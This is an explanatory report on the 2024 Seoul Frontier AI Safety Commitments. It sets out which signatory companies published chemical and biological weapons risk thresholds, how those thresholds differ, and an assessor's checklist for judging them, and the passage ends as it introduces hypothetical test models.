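# The Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments and Company Thresholds for Biological Risk

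## What the companies promised in Seoul

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, or Seoul commitments, are eight voluntary promises by AI companies to assess and limit severe risks from their most capable models. The governments of the United Kingdom and South Korea announced them on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit. The summit was the second in a series of international meetings on AI safety that began at Bletchley Park in England six months earlier. Each company promised to publish a safety framework, its policy for assessing and limiting severe risks, by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds, the points at which a severe risk becomes intolerable unless the company does enough to reduce it.

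The UK government's press release *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the sixteen companies that first agreed to the commitments. Nine were American: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The others were Cohere from Canada, Mistral AI from France, Naver and Samsung Electronics from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu.ai from China. On 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit opened, the UK government added four more companies. MLex (2025), a regulatory news service, identified them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.ai.

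The companies made their promise to two governments and, because they promised to publish, to the public. The promise has no legal force, and the text includes no penalty and assigns nobody to check compliance. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, welcomed the commitments in the UK press release but said other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them. Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. Whether the commitments can do this for biological and chemical weapons depends a good deal on the wording.

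### The ideas behind the text

The commitments cover only frontier models, which *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024) defines as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the most advanced ones. An earlier government definition had "today's most advanced models". *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) notes that the Seoul version drops "today's", so the frontier moves as models improve. A company whose models trail the leaders can therefore argue that it has no frontier model and no obligations yet, and the definition doesn't specify how close to the leaders is close enough.

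Safety frameworks were still new in 2024. *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, an issue brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes them as specifying thresholds, evaluations and mitigation strategies before a company develops a model. A company with a finished product and a launch date has a strong incentive to decide that the risk it measured is acceptable, and setting the threshold beforehand makes that harder.

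Thresholds come in two main kinds. A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and size of a harm. Koessler and colleagues give examples from older industries. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents a safe landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in ten thousand per plant-year is unacceptable, and a risk below one in a million is broadly acceptable. An AI company could similarly state the largest increase it would tolerate in the probability that someone acquires a biological weapon. A company's risk tolerance is the most risk it is willing to accept.

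A capability threshold, by contrast, is something a model can do or help a person do. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), for instance, a model reached the "high" level if it meaningfully helped people with only basic training in a relevant field create a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) threat. The definition doesn't consider how many such people exist, how many of them want to do harm, or how many people an attack would kill.

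Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds, because they concern harm directly, but much harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably and a company under pressure can produce a conveniently low estimate. They recommend combining the two. A company would first decide how much risk is too much, then map how a model's help could lead to harm and find the level of capability at which the estimated risk would exceed that limit. It would use that level as its capability threshold for day-to-day decisions. In mid-2024 the companies appeared mostly to be asking whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, without asking how likely the harm was. The Seoul text allows this, because companies may define thresholds by capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which they deploy a model, or other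 relevant factors.

Most capability thresholds for weapons are based on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. The baseline is the set of tools the person is assumed to have already. Suppose 5 in 100 people with some biology training can complete a demanding laboratory exercise with a search engine, and 15 in 100 can with a new model. The uplift is ten percentage points. If the comparison group can also use last year's model, and 14 in 100 of them succeed, the uplift falls to one point, although the new model has not changed.

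Companies can therefore change a verdict by choosing the baseline. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) used search engines and textbooks as its baseline. It expressly excluded other companies' language models, on the ground that a rival's dangerous model does not make one's own acceptable. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines "marginal risk" as the risk a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose, which lets a company count its competitors' models in the baseline. The Seoul commitments do not use the words "uplift" or "baseline", so a signatory may use either comparison or neither.

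Safeguards are measures to keep people from misusing a model's dangerous capabilities or stealing the model. Examples include training the model to refuse certain requests and securing its weights, the learned numbers that make it work.

### The eight commitments

The first commitment is to assess risks across a model's life, including before deployment and, "as appropriate", before and during training. The assessment should consider what the model can do, where the company will use it, how well the safeguards work and, where appropriate, results from outside evaluators.

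Commitment II is the one that matters most for biological risk. Companies will set out thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable unless adequately mitigated, and will assess whether a model has breached them, and how close it is to doing so. Four requirements follow on how companies should arrive at the thresholds and present them:

- input from trusted actors, including the home government (that of the country where the company has its headquarters) as appropriate
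- consistency with relevant international agreements to which the home government is party
- an explanation of how the company decided on the thresholds
- specific examples of situations in which a model would pose intolerable risk.

The last of these is harder to meet than it seems. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that most organisations still do not list misuse scenarios systematically. It is also not obvious what it would mean for a company's threshold to "align" with a treaty that bans a weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) points out that the regimes for chemical and biological weapons rest on the view that some risks call for prohibition rather than managed mitigation. The Seoul commitments rely on managed mitigation, since a company may build a model with a dangerous capability if its safeguards are good enough.

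The most useful sentence in the document for an outside assessor is in a note to the text, which adds one more condition: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." The governments did not specify who should be able to make this assessment. If it is enough that the company's own staff can, almost any threshold passes and the sentence adds little, since commitment II already obliges companies to do their own assessment. The better test is whether a competent outsider with access to the evidence could determine whether a threshold has been breached.

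Under commitment III, companies explain how they will choose and apply safeguards to keep risks within the thresholds, including security for unreleased weights. Under commitment IV, they must set out the process they will follow when risks meet or exceed a threshold, and may continue developing and deploying the model only if they assess that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", where no mitigation can keep the risk below the threshold, they commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

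The promise covers development as well as release, so it goes further than some official summaries of it. The next day, Michelle Donelan, then the UK technology secretary, spoke only of thresholds beyond which companies "won't release their models" (UK Government, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*). A company that trains a model past the threshold without adequate safeguards has still developed it, even if it keeps the model for its own staff. The text also doesn't allow a signatory to pass its own threshold because a rival has already done so.

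When a company's threshold is a capability, keeping "risks below the thresholds" has no literal meaning once a model has that capability, because safeguards can bring the risk back below a limit but leave the capability in place. The sensible reading is that each capability threshold requires a certain level of safeguards, and that the company stops if it cannot reach that level. Anthropic had written its 2023 policy this way, committing to pause training or delay deployment whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities. OpenAI scored each model before and after mitigation, and allowed deployment only if the post-mitigation score was "medium" or lower. A framework that sets a capability threshold without tying it to safeguards does not fulfil commitment IV.

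Commitments V and VI are about continued investment, internal accountability, and assigning staff and resources. An early comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, set both aside as "too meta to evaluate", which is a fair judgment for an outsider to make. Commitment VII is to be transparent with the public about all of the above, except where publication would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the benefit to society. The first exception matters for biological weapons, since a detailed account of what a model can do might itself help an attacker. Companies should share the details they withhold from the public with trusted actors. Commitment VIII is to explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part in assessing the risks, the framework and the company's adherence to it, so a company that involves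 no outsiders can meet this commitment by saying so.

A clause in the opening paragraphs affects all the commitments that follow. Because the science is changing, it allows the companies' approaches to "evolve", provided that they announce the change and their reasons in public updates. Anna Makanju of OpenAI praised this flexibility at the time. The clause plainly allows a company to move or rewrite a threshold, but it is unclear whether a company may drop one. The clause applies to "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)", so a lawyer for a signatory could argue that all eight paragraphs are adjustable, which would leave companies bound only to explain their changes. The more natural reading is that the clause covers how a company sets its thresholds rather than whether it has any, but the wording does not settle the matter.

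### How chemical and biological weapons came in

In the Seoul commitments, the companies promised to set thresholds for "severe risks". The text does not list those risks, and it does not contain the words "chemical", "biological" or "weapon".

The safety frameworks that existed in May 2024 nonetheless all covered biological weapons. Koessler and colleagues counted three companies with published policies that defined capability thresholds (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind), and all three policies covered CBRN risks. Anthropic had made biological weapons its first area of evaluation. In its press release, the UK government treated such policies as the model to follow, asking companies to publish frameworks "where they have not done so already".

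On 22 May, the summit's second day, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union agreed the Seoul Ministerial Statement, which the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces in full. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks if it could "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in developing, producing, acquiring or using chemical or biological weapons, or their means of delivery. They cited the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention, the treaties that ban those weapons. They also agreed to work with companies, academics and civil society on proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took this plan as a sign that regulators were willing to challenge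 limits that companies set for themselves.

The ministers' statement binds no company, but it makes it hard for most signatories to claim that help with such weapons falls outside "severe risks". Under the commitments, companies should define their thresholds with input from their home governments as appropriate, and those governments put their view in writing a day after the companies made their promise. The argument is weaker for the Chinese signatories, because China took part in the ministers' discussions but is not among the countries that agreed the statement.

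The Seoul commitments do not explicitly require a threshold for chemical or biological weapons. Even so, a signatory with a frontier model has not kept its promise, on any reasonable reading, if its framework does not mention these weapons. A company has a better case if it considers the risk, explains why its models do not pose it and shows its evidence. An assessor should record both that explanation and the lack of a threshold.

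### A checklist for assessing a chem-bio threshold

*Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of twelve published frameworks, found their commitments so vague that it was hard to tell whether companies had kept them. The yes-or-no questions below are based on the Seoul text. An assessor can apply them to any threshold that covers help with chemical or biological weapons, including one for a wider category such as CBRN.

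The Frontier AI Safety Commitments state that companies "will" set out thresholds, and that the thresholds "should" come with an explanation and examples. A company that sets out no thresholds has broken a promise, while one that leaves out the explanation or examples has failed to do what it agreed was right, which is a lesser fault and easier for the company to excuse.

| No. | Question | Place in the text | Verb | Words open to dispute |
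|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Did the company publish a chem-bio threshold by the Paris deadline? | Opening, II | undertake, will | "severe", "frontier" |
| 2 | Does it explain how it decided on the threshold? | II | should | "explanation" |
| 3 | Does it identify outsiders who gave input on the threshold? | II, VIII | should | "trusted actors", "as appropriate" |
| 4 | Does it give a specific example of an intolerable chemical or biological risk? | II | should | "specific" |
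| 5 | Could a competent outsider with the evidence tell whether a model has crossed the threshold? | Note on thresholds | should | "possible" |
| 6 | Does it explain how it will choose and apply safeguards for a model at the threshold? | III | will | "adequately", "robust" |
| 7 | Does it rule out both developing and deploying a model if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold? | IV | commit | "in the extreme", "they assess" |
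| 8 | Does it report whether its frontier models have reached the threshold? | II, VII | will | "disproportionate" |
| 9 | Has it published its reasons for every change to the threshold? | Opening | will | "evolve" |

The most important word is "severe", which the text doesn't define, so each company can decide how much harm qualifies. Anthropic's 2023 policy dealt with catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A company that adopted that scale could leave out a chemical attack that killed two hundred people. The ministers set no minimum number of deaths. Question 1 requires only that the threshold cover the kind of help they described, but an assessor should note any casualty figure, because it changes what the threshold covers.

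"As appropriate" occurs four times in the eight commitments, and each time it makes a duty depend on the company's judgement. In question 3, a company can decline to consult its home government and say that consultation was not appropriate. "Trusted actors" is even looser, because the text does not specify who must trust them. Read literally, the term includes a paid contractor. The fairest approach is to answer yes only if the company names the outsiders or describes them in enough detail for a reader to see whether they were independent and knew anything about biological or chemical weapons.

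Under the words "they assess" in question 7, the company judges its own remaining risk, so it can satisfy commitment IV in good faith and still be wrong. The checklist cannot correct for that. It is also limited because, as the Effective Altruism Forum comment pointed out within days of the summit, nothing in the commitments determines where a threshold should lie or whether the safeguards behind it are sufficient. A company could get nine yes answers with a threshold so high that the harm would occur before any model reached it.

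The date in question 1 is a smaller problem, because the original sixteen signatories had almost nine months to publish and the four late ones had three days. The text sets the same deadline for everybody, so a late signatory that missed it gets a "no", but that "no" should count less against Nvidia or MiniMax than against a company that agreed in May.

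## Which signatories published a biological threshold

By the Paris deadline, eight of the twenty signatories had published a threshold for biological weapons: Amazon, Anthropic, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI had published only a draft framework. Magic did not sign until February 2025, so seven of the original sixteen companies published a biological threshold on time.

Of those seven, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory) already had policies in May 2024. Four months after Seoul, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) counted four frameworks. The fourth was Magic's, so by that count no signatory had added one since May.

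Most of the other frameworks came out around the Paris summit. The main index of frameworks is by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and helped Anthropic develop the first framework. The index is dated 8 February 2025 and lists Amazon, G42, Meta, Microsoft and xAI among the publishers, though METR may have added some of these names in the following days. Naver's and Cohere's frameworks are harder to date, but both companies had probably published by 19 February. NVIDIA had published by December 2025, but it is unclear whether it met the deadline.

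The table below takes its information on weapons and thresholds from METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the twelve frameworks that existed in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* records no revisions to eight of the twelve, so METR compared the versions those companies first published. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had revised theirs, and the first three had set thresholds for biological weapons from the start. The most recent check is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, which reviewed nine companies, seven of them signatories, on evidence up to 3 June 2026. METR's comparison is the last full check for most of the other thirteen signatories.

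| Company | First framework | By the Paris deadline? | Chemical or biological weapons covered? | Threshold for them? | Last known position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Signed May 2024** | | | | | |
| Amazon | February 2025 | Yes | Both | Yes | Published, December 2025 |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Yes | Both | Yes | Version 3.4, 2026 |
| Cohere | By February 2025 | Probably | Neither | No | Published, December 2025 |
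| G42 | February 2025 | Yes | Biological | Yes | Published, December 2025 |
| Google | May 2024 | Yes | Both | Yes | In force, June 2026 |
| IBM | None | No | – | No | Summary of existing practice only |
| Inflection AI | None | No | – | No | None, December 2025 |
| Meta | February 2025 | Yes | Both | Yes | Second version, June 2026 |
| Microsoft | February 2025 | Yes | Both | Yes | Published, December 2025 |
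| Mistral AI | None | No | – | No | None, June 2026 |
| Naver | By February 2025 | Probably | Both, as an example of misuse | No | Published, December 2025 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Yes | Both | Yes | In force, June 2026 |
| Samsung Electronics | None for frontier models | No | – | No | On-device framework only |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | No | – | No | None, December 2025 |
| xAI | February 2025 (draft), August 2025 (full) | Draft only | Both | Yes, on answers given | In force, June 2026 |
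| Zhipu.ai | None | No | – | No | None, June 2026 |
| **Signed February 2025** | | | | | |
| 01.AI | None | No | – | No | None, December 2025 |
| Magic | July 2024 | Yes | Biological | Yes, "illustrative" | Published, December 2025 |
| MiniMax | None | No | – | No | None, December 2025 |
| NVIDIA | By December 2025 | Unclear | Both | General risk categories only | Published, December 2025 |

A "yes" in the threshold column means only that a threshold exists, and Magic's is the weakest. In its policy, Magic lists biological weapons as "potentially" a threat to consider, calls its capability levels illustrative, and promises proper tests before it deploys a frontier coding model. Some thresholds have changed since METR compared them. METR's *Published company policies* lists five versions of Anthropic's policy from 2026.

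### Why the counts differ

Depending on the test, the number of companies that kept the promise can be as high as twelve or as low as six.

| Test | Original sixteen | All twenty |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework for severe risks | 10 | 12 |
| Covered chemical or biological weapons in it | 9 | 11 |
| Set a threshold for biological weapons | 8 | 9 |
| Set one by the Paris deadline, drafts excluded | 7 | 8 |
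| Set a threshold for both biological and chemical weapons | 7 | 7 |
| Fulfilled every component of the promise (Midas Project, February 2025) | 6 | Not assessed |

METR's count of twelve is the most generous because it includes any company that has published a policy for managing severe risks from frontier models, whatever the policy contains. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by the non-profit SaferAI, describes the same twelve as having fulfilled their commitment to publish. That description is fair, but publishing a framework is little evidence of its quality. SaferAI scored the frameworks between 8% and 34% against risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and no company reached 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate.

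METR then looked for capability thresholds and found them in nine of the twelve frameworks, all but those of Cohere, Naver and NVIDIA. Because NVIDIA signed late, the count among the original sixteen signatories falls from ten to eight. All nine frameworks cover biological weapons, so this is the most useful of the published counts for judging the promise on biological risk. It is less useful for chemical weapons, which the ministers in Seoul also named, because G42 and Magic cover only biological ones.

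METR lists ten of the original sixteen companies as having published a framework. That count is easy to confuse with one from the Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, which reported on 19 February 2025 that ten of the same sixteen had *failed* to fulfil every component of the commitment in public. The ten included Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Anthropic received the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

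The two findings are compatible. Six of the original signatories have no framework on METR's list, and they are probably the six that received F grades. If so, the other ten, including Naver and Cohere, had published something by 19 February, but four of them still fell short. Meta and xAI were two of the four. Naver and Cohere are the likeliest candidates for the other two, since neither has a capability threshold, but the Midas Project's announcement does not name the other two companies.

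One weakness of Meta's framework is that the company promised to secure a dangerous model against theft only as far as was "commercially practicable". Google's framework, revised in the same week, said that its adoption of the protocols "may depend on whether such organizations across the field adopt similar protocols". The Seoul text makes no exception for cost or for what rivals do. An assessor who wants a firm commitment will therefore fail documents that METR was right to include, because METR was only recording what the policies contained.

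METR's comparison can also be used to test compliance with Commitment IV, which requires a company to stop both development and deployment if it cannot keep the risk below its threshold. Six of the original signatories have capability thresholds and conditions for halting both: Anthropic, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Amazon and xAI have no condition for halting development. The Midas Project also found that six companies complied, but Meta was not one of them.

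### Frameworks with a missing or doubtful threshold

xAI's case turns on both timing and content. Brittney Gallagher of the Midas Project, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes the draft of February 2025 as largely placeholders. It did include specific capability thresholds, according to *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*, but xAI removed them from the full version, which it released in August 2025, six months late. xAI could argue that it had promised to publish and did publish. The better view is that a company has not set a threshold while it is still circulating a draft, and xAI's later deletion of the thresholds supports that view.

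The August version does have an unusual chem-bio threshold. xAI will deploy a system only if it answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on an internal biology and chemistry test, which the company built with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. METR counts this as a capability threshold, which seems generous. A model could know a great deal about making a weapon and still pass by refusing to discuss it, so the test mainly measures xAI's safeguards rather than the model's abilities. The Seoul commitments allow thresholds based on safeguards, so xAI belongs in the count of nine, but a strict count of capability thresholds would include only eight companies.

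It is also unclear what happens if an xAI model fails the company's acceptance criterion for deployment. METR credits xAI with conditions for halting deployment, and the criterion does look like one on paper. But the Future of Life Institute found no procedure linking a breach to a deployment decision, objected that the framework does not require anyone to apply the criterion, and called the thresholds effectively non-binding.

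Naver's framework gives biochemical weapons as an example of misuse and sets conditions for halting deployment. METR did not find a capability threshold in it, meaning a level of help with a weapon at which those conditions would apply. Without one, outsiders can't tell how dangerous a model would have to be before Naver might hold it back. On the checklist, Naver gets credit for covering the subject and a "no" on question 1.

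NVIDIA comes closer. Its framework lists CBRN among the potential risks of frontier models and assigns each model a general risk category based on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. The Seoul text lets companies consider where a model is deployed, so a general score is acceptable in principle. The top category could serve as an intolerable-risk threshold if it were clear what kind of help with a weapon would put a model there. METR found no capability threshold in the framework, but it did find conditions for halting development. A lenient assessor might give NVIDIA partial credit.

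Cohere's framework covers malicious uses, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination. METR's list of the risks it covers includes neither chemical nor biological weapons. SaferAI reports that Cohere excluded radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models acting or copying themselves autonomously, because studies of their likelihood were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency".

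This explanation has some value because few companies explain their exclusions at all. SaferAI scored only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 above 10% for documenting why they left risks out. But Cohere's reason, as SaferAI reports it, concerns radiological and nuclear weapons and does not mention biological or chemical ones. It would be weak even if it did, because poor methods for estimating a risk leave its size unknown, and the companies in Seoul agreed to set thresholds knowing how poor the methods were. To justify the exclusion, Cohere would need evidence that its models cannot help, not just that the risk is uncertain. METR also found no conditions in Cohere's framework for halting development or deployment, so the document does little about the risks it does cover.

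These four companies and Magic have the five lowest overall scores in SaferAI's review, from 16% for xAI and NVIDIA down to 8% for Cohere. The exception to the pattern is xAI's 21% for risk analysis and evaluation, the part of the review that deals with thresholds, where it equals Anthropic. SaferAI rewards measurable limits, and xAI's is one of the few with a number in it. (G42's 24%, the third-highest overall score, needs a caution of its own, because SaferAI helped to write G42's framework.)

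### IBM and Samsung

Assessors disagree on whether six or eight signatories have failed to publish, because they treat IBM and Samsung differently. METR puts the two in a separate category from the companies that published and those that did not. SaferAI lists twelve companies that published and six that did not, and leaves out IBM and Samsung. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, count eight of the twenty signatories as having failed to publish, which must include IBM and Samsung.

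Eight is the correct count under the promise the companies made, because IBM's document does not fulfill it. METR describes the document as a summary of IBM's existing AI governance practices, without a framework for managing severe risks. A company could have kept the promise by writing down practices it already had before Seoul, as Anthropic could have done, but only if those practices included thresholds for severe risks. A summary that does not address severe risks cannot contain such thresholds.

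Samsung published a safety framework for on-device AI, meaning models that run on a phone or another product instead of in a data centre. Such models have to be small, and small models are rarely the most capable. Samsung's best defence is therefore that it has no frontier model to set a threshold for. That may well be true, but the on-device framework does not settle whether the promise applies. If Samsung trained a much larger model, nobody outside the company would know when it would consider the risk from biological weapons intolerable.

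### The six companies with no framework

METR and SaferAI list the same six companies as having published nothing: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. Neither organisation records a reason from any of them. Inflection AI and the Technology Innovation Institute could perhaps argue, as Samsung does, that they have no frontier model. If so, they could have published a paragraph saying this by February 2025, with some test results for an assessor to check.

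MiniMax and 01.AI can be excused for missing the deadline because they signed late, but METR still listed neither as a publisher ten months after the summit. Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2026 that none of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework. Chinese regulation may be part of the reason. Developers must pass a security assessment before offering a model to the public, but the rules mainly cover content and conventional security and do not require thresholds for catastrophic risks. In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI published a risk management framework, including "red lines" for biological threats, as an example for other developers.

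Unlike the other signatories without a published framework, Zhipu (now Z.ai) claimed to have published one. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), it described its safety framework as "Published & Implementation in progress". METR and SaferAI found no such document, and the Institute's own 2026 index also lists it as unpublished. The survey answers suggest that parts of the framework may exist internally. Zhipu said it had a written policy of notifying a regulator if a model exceeded its "unacceptable-risk" threshold, which implies that it has a threshold. It also reported testing versions of its models that it had deliberately trained for dangerous tasks, including biological and chemical ones. OpenAI and xAI said they did no such testing.

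A survey answer is weak evidence, and Zhipu may have been thinking of some other document. xAI gave the same answer about its framework when only a draft was public. Zhipu also said in the survey that it had a plan for controlling artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do most things people can, but preferred not to release it because its models had not reached that level. That reason does not justify withholding a threshold, which is supposed to be public before a model reaches it. In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) reported that the company was developing a plan for existential risk. Six months later the Institute still found no framework, and criticised the company for leaving the matter to government guidance.

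The omission matters more at Zhipu than at the other five companies because its models are capable. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and modify it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested it and judged it probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, with overall capabilities similar to those of an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models in the comparison. In a test by SaferAI, GLM-5.2 refused none of the dual-use biology tasks, meaning tasks with both legitimate and harmful applications, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

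Zhipu could still argue that a model six months behind the leaders is not a frontier model, and the Seoul definition is loose enough to allow this, but its own conduct makes the argument harder to defend. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Zhipu postponed releasing the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards. The delay was over hacking, not biology, but it implies that Zhipu already has some idea of a threshold. Zhipu has not said publicly what the equivalent would be for biological weapons.

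The French company Mistral AI had no framework at the time of the Paris summit, and the Future of Life Institute found none in June 2026. Mistral did not answer the Institute's survey, and the Institute says Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier models. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can use to show that they comply with EU law. The code requires signatories to write a safety framework with measurable risk tiers, covering CBRN among other risks, and send it to the EU's AI Office. Mistral may therefore have given the AI Office a chemical and biological threshold without publishing it, although it promised in Seoul to publish one.

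## Comparing the published thresholds on the same test cases

The nine published thresholds for biological weapons differ in whom they cover, which weapons count and what the company compares its model with. Most describe a model that gives someone with little training substantial help with a highly dangerous weapon. When an assessor applies all nine thresholds to the same three hypothetical models, none of the models gets the same result under every threshold.

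### How to read a threshold

A chem-bio threshold is usually one long sentence. It is easier to judge after breaking it into six parts:

- who gets the help, such as a novice, a science graduate or a team of experts
- what kind of agent the help concerns: chemical, biological or both
- whether the agent is known or novel
- how much help the model gives
- the baseline for measuring that help
- how much harm would result.

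The "High" threshold in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to models that can give "novice" actors "meaningful counterfactual assistance" with known biological or chemical agents. "Counterfactual" means compared with what the person could have done otherwise, and the baseline is unlimited access to the tools available in 2021. The threshold doesn't specify a level of harm, but elsewhere OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars.

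OpenAI defines a "novice" as anyone with a basic relevant technical background. A model that helped only biology students would therefore cross the threshold, although most people would not call those students novices.

A model crosses a threshold only if it meets every condition, so each added condition makes the threshold harder to reach. A company that has not fixed its baseline in advance can choose one after seeing the test results.

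### The current wording

METR's comparison of the frameworks dates from December 2025, and five of the nine companies have reissued theirs since. Anthropic's current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026. The company had revised its threshold for novel weapons on 26 May "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 on 17 April. In the same month, Meta replaced its first framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it described as significantly updated and more rigorous.

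Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026) still describes the CBRN risk in general terms, as "significant capability uplift" to someone seeking a weapon. The table below uses the levels METR quoted from the previous edition, so the verdicts on Microsoft hold only if the company has kept those levels.

xAI needs a similar caution. Its limit of fewer than 1 in 20 answers to restricted questions comes from the framework of August 2025, where xAI (2025) referred to quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize". xAI replaced that document on 31 December with one that xAI (2025) again described as containing quantitative thresholds, and replaced it once more on 30 June 2026. In the June version, xAI (2026) sorts model behaviour into abuse potential, concerning propensities and dual-use capabilities. The verdicts below apply to the August limit.

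OpenAI has kept the April 2025 wording of its Preparedness Framework's thresholds. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules, sorts CBRN risks into three tiers, and the upper two repeat that wording. OpenAI (2026) calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. For Amazon, G42 and Magic, the wording comes from their first frameworks.

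| Company, version and level | Who gets help | Agent | Known or novel | How much help | Baseline | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Anthropic**, 3.4, July 2026: non-novel weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds" | Chemical or biological | Known | "Significantly help" to make or obtain, and deploy | None stated | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" |
| **Anthropic**: novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Chemical or biological | Novel | Replaces scarce, world-leading specialists from design to use | Best AI models of 2023 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
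| **OpenAI**, 2, April 2025: High | "Novice" with basic relevant training | Chemical or biological | Known | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | Tools of 2021 | Thousands of casualties, by general definition |
| **OpenAI**: Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model works alone | Any for experts; biological if the model works alone | Novel; also known if the model works alone | "Enable" an expert, or do all the work | None stated in the threshold | "Highly dangerous" for experts' agents |
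| **Google DeepMind**, 3.1, April 2026: critical level | "Low to medium resourced actors" | CBRN | Either | "Uplift in reference scenarios" | No generative AI | "Severe scale" |
| **Google DeepMind**: tracked level | The same | CBRN | Either | The same | No generative AI | "Significant but not severe" |
| **Meta**, 2, April 2026: outcome 1 | Low- and moderate-skill actors | Chemical or biological | Known | "Substantially contribute" | Existing tools without general-purpose AI | Medium-impact weapon |
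| **Meta**: outcome 2 | High-skilled actors | Chemical or biological | Equivalent to known | The same | The same | High-impact weapon |
| **Meta**: outcome 3 | High-skilled actors | Biological | Novel | The same | The same | High-impact weapon |
| **Microsoft**, levels quoted December 2025: High | Experts, or people with a science education | CBRN | Novel for experts, known for others | "Meaningful uplift" | None stated | None stated |
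| **Microsoft**: Critical | Experts, or low-skilled actors | CBRN | Novel for experts, known for others | "Meaningful uplift", or much lower barriers | None stated | "Highly dangerous" for novel threats |
| **Amazon**, February 2025 | A non-expert | CBRN | Either | Enough to "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon | Other public research or tools | Severe risk to public safety |
| **G42**, February 2025 | A person with introductory biology, or a weapon designer | Biological | Either | "Enabling" the beginner, "facilitating" novel design | None stated | Much greater damage, for novel weapons only |
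| **Magic**, July 2024 | A non-expert or an expert | Biological | Any for non-experts, novel for experts | The person "can synthesize" the agent | None stated | Pandemic, for non-experts only |
| **xAI**, August 2025 | Anyone | Chemical and biological questions | Not specified | Answers to 1 in 20 restricted questions or more | None | None stated |

Meta adds a separate scale to the three outcomes it wants to prevent, rating each model as moderate or lower, high, or critical risk. A model is high risk if deploying it could "substantially contribute" to any scenario behind an outcome. It is critical if continued development alone could do so, or if deployment could "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk.

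### Three imagined models

Each imagined model puts pressure on a different part of the thresholds.

Model A helps a science graduate with only introductory biology make and use a known biological agent. The graduate could not have done this with a search engine. A rival's model, which anyone can download for free, gives the same help.

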